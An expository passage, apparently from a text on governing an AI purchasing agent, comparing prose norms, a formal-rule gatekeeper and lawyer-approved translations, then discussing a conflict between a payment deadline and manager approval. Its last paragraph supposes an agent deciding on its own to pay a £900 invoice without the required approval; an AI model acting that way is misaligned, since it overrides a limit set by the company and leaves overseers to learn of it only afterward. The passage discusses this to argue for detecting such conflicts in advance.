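The purchasing agent's three norms call for different things, and none of the arrangements handles all of them well:

| | Precision | Coverage | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works from prose | Varies with the model, the wording and the method of interpretation | All three norms, including cases nobody foresaw | People can test its behaviour but can't prove that it will comply |
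| A gatekeeper applies formal rules | Exact, if the facts it receives are right | Norm a, and other limits on separate actions | People can prove what the rules allow and keep a log of every refusal |
| A model translates and a lawyer approves | Exact once the lawyer has approved it, though the translation may be wrong | Norms a and b; norm c only by referring the judgement to a person or a model | The lawyer can try out cases before the agent starts work |

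The company could combine them. A lawyer could approve formal versions of norms a and b, the gatekeeper could enforce a, another program could track the deadlines for b, and the model could follow c from the prose. The company would then have to maintain two versions of its rules and apply every amendment to both.

Suppose a valid invoice for £900 is due today and every manager is away. Norm b requires the payment and norm a forbids it. If the company had written both norms in a formal language, software could have found the conflict before the agent started work, and the company could have decided which norm takes priority. An agent working only from the prose might respond sensibly, for example by asking the supplier for another day. But it might instead decide that paying on time matters more than the manager's approval, and the company would find out only after the payment.
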